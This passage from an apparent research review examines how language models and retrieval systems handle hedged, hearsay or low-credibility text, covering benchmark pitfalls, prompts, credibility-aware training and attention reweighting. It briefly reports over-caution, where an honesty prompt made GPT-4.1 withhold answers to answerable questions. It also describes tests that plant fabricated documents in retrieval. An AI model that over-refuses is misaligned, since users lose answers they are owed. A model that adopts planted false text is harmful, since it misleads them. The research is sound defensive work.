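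Researchers should also run any detector on rewrites of sources that were already confident. Kwon gave mem0 ten remarks containing hedged hearsay and five confident ones. The word-based checker flagged five of the eight memories that mem0 stored from the hearsay. It also flagged one of the five confident ones, a false alarm set off by the phrase "system of record". Mem0 stored nothing for the other two hearsay remarks. Researchers should report such omissions separately, because a system can't drop the hedge from a remark it doesn't store.

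The source text affects the result as much as the detector does. Of 20 bad memories written from conversations full of hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, an attribution or a similar qualification. Of 29 written from business e-mails, only two had, and the rest contained claims that were wrong, invented or merely inferred. A test made entirely of hedged remarks therefore measures how a model treats hedges, but not how often lost hedges cause problems in practice.

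*The SMeL Test* (2025) examines whether models prefer better sources. It uses documents generated in the style of encyclopaedias, news articles and fan fiction, then repeats the experiment with real news articles in case the generated ones had skewed the results.

### Labels that give the answer away

Suppose a model sees two port numbers for a server, one labelled "[OUTDATED]", and has to give the current one. It can answer correctly by picking the number without the label. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found such a label in an earlier version of a benchmark for memory systems. Removing it lowered the accuracy of the comparison systems by up to 14 points. Those systems could not track which fact was newer, so their higher scores had depended on the label. Yadav now requires the old and new versions of a fact to differ only in the value that changed.

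A test of whether a model uses markers can avoid markers that give away the answer. A model only has to reject a value labelled "[OUTDATED]", but if one value is labelled "recorded in March" and the other "recorded in June", it has to work out which is more likely to be current. Similarly, a model told "this claim is false" only has to accept that statement, while a model told "nobody has checked this claim" has to decide how far to trust the claim. A benchmark that includes both kinds of marker should report their scores separately, or high scores on the explicit markers will hide failures on the others.

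### Forced choices and stated trust

Removing the option to abstain can create errors. Yadav's comparison systems retrieved both the old and the new value of a setting, with nothing to show which was which. One of these, an ordinary retrieval system, gave the old value for 5% of the questions about configuration settings when it could decline to answer, and for 35% when it couldn't. The errors in the higher figure were largely guesses that the system would otherwise have avoided, but the lower figure doesn't show how often it failed to answer.

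A test of markers should report how often the model adopts the claim, rejects it and abstains for each wording. A hedge that moves a model from adopting a claim to abstaining has had an effect, but a forced choice could hide that effect or make it look like a preference for the other answer. Some models almost never abstain even when they can, so the researcher should also record the probability of each option where it is available.

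A model's stated preferences can contradict its answers, so asking it whether it trusts rumours less than confirmed reports is not a reliable test. Schuster and colleagues found such contradictions when they studied preferences between sources. Asking also made the models look more alike than they were. Agreement between models on which sources were better, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.77 when the researchers asked them directly and 0.59 when they inferred the ranking from the models' answers. A developer who relied on the stated preferences would have expected the models to behave much alike, but some favoured opposite sources in their answers.

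## Which prompts and training methods help?

Developers can change a model's instructions, the way they present retrieved text to it, or the model itself. Changing the instructions has reduced errors but not eliminated them. Training has produced larger gains, but with labels such as "high credibility" rather than the hedges and hearsay markers that people write.

### Telling a model to keep the certainty

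Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase research findings and rewrite them as news. They then added instructions to keep the meaning intact, to add nothing unsupported, and to leave the certainty of the text unchanged, one at a time until the prompt contained all three. Averaged over five models, the share of paraphrases that changed the source's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news rewrites that did so fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

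Under the original news prompt, 39.7% of rewrites sounded surer than the source and 24.6% less sure. The instructions about meaning and unsupported content reduced changes in both directions, so the bias towards certainty remained. The instruction about certainty nearly removed it. With all three instructions, roughly a fifth of rewrites sounded surer than the source and roughly a fifth less sure.

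A model can therefore show no bias on average and still get two rewrites in five wrong. If it changes "may cause" to "causes" in one article and "causes" to "may cause" in another, the errors cancel out in the average, but both articles misreport their sources. The share of paraphrases that sounded surer than their source fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that sounded less sure fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%. The instructions seem to have discouraged confident wording more than they helped the models match each rewrite to its source.

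The true error rate is probably somewhat below 40%, because the judge sometimes marks equally certain texts as different in certainty. Many of the remaining changes may also be slight, as they were under the original prompts.

Belem and colleagues did not test the three instructions on X-ray reports. In hospital summaries, the best of three models given a similar instruction preserved the status of only 63% of the findings it mentioned. Instructions to keep hedges and sources worked better for some agents' memories, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the wording.

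### Reminders, recalibration and simpler passages

Shayegh and colleagues designed a question-answering strategy with one part for each of the three failures they found. It reduced errors in context-certainty obedience by an average of 25% across their eight models, without retraining.

One part reminds the model of its prior knowledge. When a passage gives 1942 as a possible opening date for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, reminding the model that it had answered "1932" gives it both dates, so it no longer has to choose between giving a doubtful date and giving no answer.

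Another part recalibrates certainty to correct errors in how the model interprets the certainty expressed in the passage. For example, if a model treated a claim marked as 60% certain as though it were 80% certain, a developer who had measured this error could compensate for it. The correction would have to be specific to the model, since models differ in how they respond to the same phrase.

The last part simplifies the passage, because models relied too much on complex ones. A simplified council report might put the closure of the footbridge and the engineer's reservation in the same sentence. If a language model does the simplifying, it may drop hedges, as often happens in rewriting. A developer should check that the simpler passage expresses the same degree of certainty as the original before using it to answer the question.

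A 25% reduction would lower an average error of 0.20 to 0.15, so most of the error would remain. Models score better on this measure when they follow the text more closely, so a model that improves may also more closely follow fabricated text that is worded confidently.

Other researchers have used methods similar to the reminder but did not study hedges. *Astute RAG* (2025) describes a system that draws out what the model already knows, combines it with the retrieved documents while tracking the source of each piece, and chooses an answer based on reliability. In tests with Gemini and Claude models, it was the only retrieval method that matched or beat the models' unaided answers when retrieval was at its worst. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, found that spelling out, at the time of answering, the conflict between a document and the model's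 belief made answers more robust.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* proposes two ways to settle such a conflict. In one, the model reasons about whether to trust the document or its own knowledge more. In the other, software extracts the model's confidence and uses a fixed rule to pick the answer. A fixed rule is easier to inspect, and a developer could add a term that lowers the document's weight when it contains a hedge. But every method that relies on the model's own knowledge fails when that knowledge is wrong or out of date.

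### Prompts that ask for honesty about uncertainty

Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, tested prompts that ask a RAG system to admit uncertainty. They adapted 30 multiple-choice questions from TrustLLM, an existing benchmark, and gave each a relevant passage, an incomplete one and an irrelevant one, for a total of 90 items. Some questions were factual, while others asked for a preference, a moral judgement or agreement with the user. GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1 answered under four sets of instructions:

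- The basic prompt told the model to answer from the passage alone.
- The honesty prompt added that the user valued truthfulness about certainty.
- The relevance prompt also gave the model a score for how closely the passage matched the question, and presented it as the model's certainty.
- The two-step prompt had the model answer once, added scores for how closely that answer matched the passage and the question, and asked for a new answer.

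Two models answered 90 items with each prompt, giving 180 answers per prompt. They answered "I don't know" 106 times with the basic prompt, 124 times with the honesty prompt, 149 times with the relevance prompt and 142 times with the two-step prompt. The simple request for honesty therefore accounted for 18 of the 43 extra "I don't know" answers that the relevance prompt produced.

Di Scala and colleagues regard most of this caution as appropriate, since many of the questions have no objective answer. But even with relevant passages, GPT-4.1 gave a definite answer to 22 of the 30 questions with the basic prompt and to only 12 with the relevance prompt. The model already answered "I don't know" to all six questions about preferences with the basic prompt, so they can't explain the drop. Only two of the other questions were meant to be unanswerable, so at least eight of the ten questions that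 lost a definite answer had passages that were supposed to contain a full answer. Some of this looks like over-caution, though the numbers are small and several of the questions were about morals or opinions.

The added instructions could stop a model from giving a wrong answer, but they never made it switch from one definite answer to another, so they didn't lead it to the right one.

The scores would also be a poor guide to whether a text hedges its claims. They measure similarity between embeddings, and Kwon found that sentences with "probably" or "reportedly" were about as similar to a flat claim as a confident paraphrase was. A page that reported a rumour about the exact subject of the question could therefore get a high score, and the prompt would then instruct the model to be confident. Di Scala and colleagues briefly tried a more relevant instruction, to "convey as much certainty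 as given", but left it out because it had little effect.

### Labels on passages and a second look

The label that introduces a passage can greatly affect how often models adopt its content. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models*, Zhu (2026) gave models misleading text with difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and varied the label that indicated the text's role, such as instruction or example. Changing the label shifted the rate at which models adopted the misleading content by 56 to 84 percentage points.

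Developers could use this to make models defer less to retrieved text. But a label that is the same on every passage doesn't help a model tell good passages from bad ones, so it would probably also reduce the use of true information. The label can also confound tests of new prompts. If a prompt asks for attention to hedges and also changes the heading above the passage, the heading could produce the whole improvement. Zhu recommends that benchmarks report these labels.

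Asking a model to reconsider its answer can restore caution it first left out. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) examined whether models warn that a correlation may not show cause and effect. Of 200 responses to prompts that sought a recommendation, only one included the warning. When the researchers asked the models to reconsider from a causal perspective, the models identified the problems themselves and added the missing caution. The paper concludes that the models could still express caution but the request for advice had suppressed it.

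A developer could similarly ask a model to compare its draft with the source's hedges before sending it. However, the request to reconsider included a hint about the kind of fault to look for, and a model given such a hint may also find fault with a sound claim. A fair test would include drafts that need no correction.

### Training on credibility labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to take account of labels that rate each passage's credibility as high, medium or low. They call this credibility-aware generation. They began with existing collections of questions, documents and dialogues, and prepared about 15,000 training items in three steps:

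1. They divided the material into whole documents and single sentences, so that the model would learn to handle labels on both.
2. A search component scored how well each piece matched the question, and they converted the scores into the three levels. They preferred levels to exact scores because levels are simpler and small scoring errors matter less.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that weighed both the content and the labels. This explanation replaced the original short answer.

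They then fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to produce the explanation from the question and the labelled text. In symbols, training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, \text{labelled documents}, y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_i$ is the next piece of the explanation and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Nothing in this formula refers to credibility. The model learns to use the labels only because doing so helps it predict explanations that use them.

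The table shows results on three tests, where a perfect score is 1. HotpotQA questions require several documents. The "dated news" test mixes current articles with outdated or irrelevant ones, and three quarters of the articles in the "fake news" test are fabricated.

| Model | HotpotQA | Dated news | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, no labels | 0.366 | 0.484 | 0.204 |
| Llama 2 13B, labels | 0.360 | 0.497 | 0.227 |
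| Llama 2 13B, labels and training | 0.514 | 0.816 | 0.483 |
| Mistral 7B, no labels | 0.288 | 0.596 | 0.204 |
| Mistral 7B, labels | 0.274 | 0.686 | 0.315 |
| Mistral 7B, labels and training | 0.502 | 0.836 | 0.613 |
| ChatGPT, no labels | 0.334 | 0.646 | 0.231 |
| ChatGPT, labels | 0.422 | 0.704 | 0.408 |

Credibility labels alone hardly helped Llama 2, while training produced large gains. ChatGPT's score on fake news rose from 0.231 to 0.408 when labels were added, so Pan and colleagues go too far in concluding that models without such training have little sensitivity to the labels. The newer models in Motwani's study also responded well to trust labels without special training, so developers may need that training less now than they did in 2024.

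Part of the gain did not come from learning to use the labels. The training data included other questions from HotpotQA, so the models had been trained on that kind of task. On fake news, a comparison model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.383 when it was given the labels, not far below the 0.442 of the smallest credibility-trained model. The gap was much wider on dated news, at 0.564 against 0.810, which is better evidence that the models learned to use the labels.

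The fake news test was also easier than a real search, because every fabricated article had a low label and every genuine one a high label. A model could have succeeded by reading only the articles marked "high", but the best model scored only 0.613. Since no accurate article had a low label, the test couldn't show whether models would wrongly ignore one that did.

The training did carry over to labels with new meanings, though the labels still used the same three levels. They represented relevance during training, but a mixture of date and relevance in one news test and the type of source in the other. To use such a model on a page containing "reportedly", a developer would first need to decide whether the word means medium or low credibility. The training doesn't address that decision, which is much of the difficulty.

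### Reducing attention to doubtful documents

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies credibility scores to a language model's attention heads, the components that control how much it draws on each earlier part of its input. The method reduces the attention that selected heads give to documents with low scores, and it doesn't require retraining the model.

It first rescales the documents' scores to run from 0 to 1:

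$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of document $i$ and $S$ is the set of all the scores. The method multiplies the attention on each document by $\bar{s}_i$, then rescales the results so that they again add up to one. Suppose a head divides its attention among three documents in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their credibility scores are 10, 4 and 1. The rescaled scores are 1, 1/3 and 0, so the new proportions are about 0.83, 0.17 and 0. (In practice some attention also goes to the question, whose weight is multiplied by 1.)

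To choose the heads, Deng and colleagues gave the model questions with one false document among true ones. For each head, they measured how much the probability of the false answer fell when that head stopped attending to the false document. They averaged this fall over 100 questions and selected the heads with the largest averages. Selecting heads mattered because changing all of them reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one set of questions from 36.9% to 22.4%.

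In the main test, each question came with four documents from Wikipedia and one false document written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on two collections of questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA. The columns "scores in prompt" and "low scores removed" use credibility scores that GPT-3.5 assigned.

| Questions and model | No false document | False document, no defence | Scores in prompt | Low scores removed | CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores | CrAM, perfect scores |
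|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, Qwen1.5 7B | 27.6 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 29.1 |
| NQ, Llama 2 13B | 28.9 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 33.6 |
| NQ, Llama 3 8B | 33.1 | 16.0 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 36.9 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen1.5 7B | 55.3 | 25.0 | 29.7 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 52.9 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | 62.5 | 28.0 | 20.5 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 64.3 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 57.7 | 62.2 | 64.4 |

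A single false document cut accuracy by half or more in most results, and CrAM recovered most of the loss. On Natural Questions, CrAM's accuracy fell by 6 to 8.5 points when scores from GPT-3.5 replaced perfect scores. With the GPT-3.5 scores, CrAM was only 1.4 to 4.5 points better than removing documents that scored below a threshold.

With perfect scores, removing the false document would leave the four true ones, so the fair comparison is with the column for no false document. CrAM did better than that on Natural Questions, but on TriviaQA it did worse with two models and about equally well with the third. Deng and colleagues suggest that the false documents sometimes helped because they mentioned the right answer while denying it, as in a statement that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. If so, the advantage over removal comes partly from how GPT-3.5 wrote the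 documents.

CrAM also outperformed Pan and colleagues' trained 13-billion-parameter model when both were given perfect credibility scores and the input contained one to three false documents. CrAM requires no training, but it does require access to the model's internal workings, which most commercial services don't provide.

The rescaling makes the method a poor fit for degrees of doubt. The lowest-scoring document always gets a weight of zero in the selected heads, however good it is. If one page scores 10 and another scores 9 because its author wrote "probably", the hedged page gets no weight in those heads. If all the documents have the same score, or there is only one document, the formula divides zero by zero, so a developer would need a separate rule for those cases. A weight that depended only on the document's own score would avoid both problems. The method also scores whole documents,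 whereas a hedge usually applies to one claim.

### Training a model not to count copies

Schuster and colleagues tried to stop models from preferring a claim from a weak source once the input repeats it. They first told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard mere repetition. This moved the models back towards their original preferences, but usually not far enough.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using a copy of itself as the teacher. The teacher saw two conflicting tables from different sources and gave each answer a probability. The student saw the same pair, and also a version in which one table appeared twice. Training pushed the student to give the teacher's probabilities in both situations:

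$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D_{KL}\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(U)\big) + 0.8\,D_{KL}\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(R)\big).$$

Here $t$ and $s$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $U$ is the input without repetition and $R$ is the input with it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second, which has four times the weight, penalises any change caused by the repetition. The researchers then trained for another 200 steps on the first term alone, to restore preferences the model might have lost.

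The training data contained 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented entities, with newspapers and named people as the sources. The test used 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources. The table shows averages over seven training runs, in percentage points. The fine-tuned model was also prompted to consider credibility, so the gains come from the fine-tuning and the prompt together.

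| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government and social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

After training, repetition had 79.2% less effect in the first comparison and 78.3% less in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for a government source over an unattributed table. Its preference for government over social media became nearly three times as strong, so "preserving" source preferences isn't quite accurate. That preference was small to begin with, and the increase may be harmless or even desirable, but the training was meant to leave source preferences unchanged.

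The improvement carried over to kinds of sources the model had not seen in training, but the format stayed the same, with short tables and two possible answers. Schuster and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings, and point out that simply removing duplicates would have worked in this one. Real pages are harder to deduplicate because they may repeat a claim in different words.

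This training could also teach a model to treat any repeated claim as a copy and so ignore genuine corroboration. Every repeated claim in the training data was in fact a copy, so a test for this problem would need independent reports that agree.

Training can also make a model too resistant to documents in general. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes Structure-Aware Training, a method that makes a model's beliefs less brittle when the surrounding text challenges them. The paper warns that the same technique could make wrong beliefs harder to correct with evidence. A model trained this way might resist hedged corrections as well as hedged falsehoods.

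### Penalising changes in certainty

Belem and colleagues propose several ways to make models preserve the level of certainty in each rewrite, but they haven't tested any of them. The simplest is to put examples of good rewrites in the prompt. Another is to generate several candidates and have a second model reject those that sound more or less certain than the source.

If each candidate had an independent 40% chance of changing the certainty, all five candidates for a sentence would do so about 1% of the time ($0.4^5 \approx 0.01$). The real figure would be higher because a model's candidates will tend to share the same error. Models are more likely to distort some sentences than others, and the more certain wording is often a model's most probable output. The method would also need a reliable judge, and even the best one that Belem and colleagues tested agreed only moderately with human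 opinion.

Their other proposals involve training. A developer could fine-tune a model on rewrites that preserve certainty, or use preference training, which shows the model pairs of outputs and teaches it to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model would instead produce rewrites and receive a score for each. One possible score is

$$R = q - \lambda\,|\delta|,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the rewrite, $\delta$ is the change in expressed certainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without $q$, the model could get a perfect score by copying the source. Without the absolute value, a rewrite that weakened a firm claim would earn a bonus, and the model would learn to add hedges everywhere.

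Preference data would need the same balance. If every source were hedged, the cautious rewrite would always be preferred, and the model might learn to sound unsure whatever the source. Half the pairs should therefore have firm sources, with the firm rewrite preferred. This would counteract the bias against expressions of uncertainty in the preference data that earlier researchers examined, without creating the opposite bias.

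No one seems to have published a study that trains a model with such a penalty, or that trains one on passages with ordinary hedges and then tests it on unfamiliar ones. It is doubtful that the gains would carry over, because models respond so differently to similar phrases. A useful experiment would train on some markers, such as "probably" and "reportedly", and test on others, such as "word is" or a remark about a half-heard speech. It would also include hedged claims that are true and a reliable second source, so that a model couldn't do well just by refusing more often.
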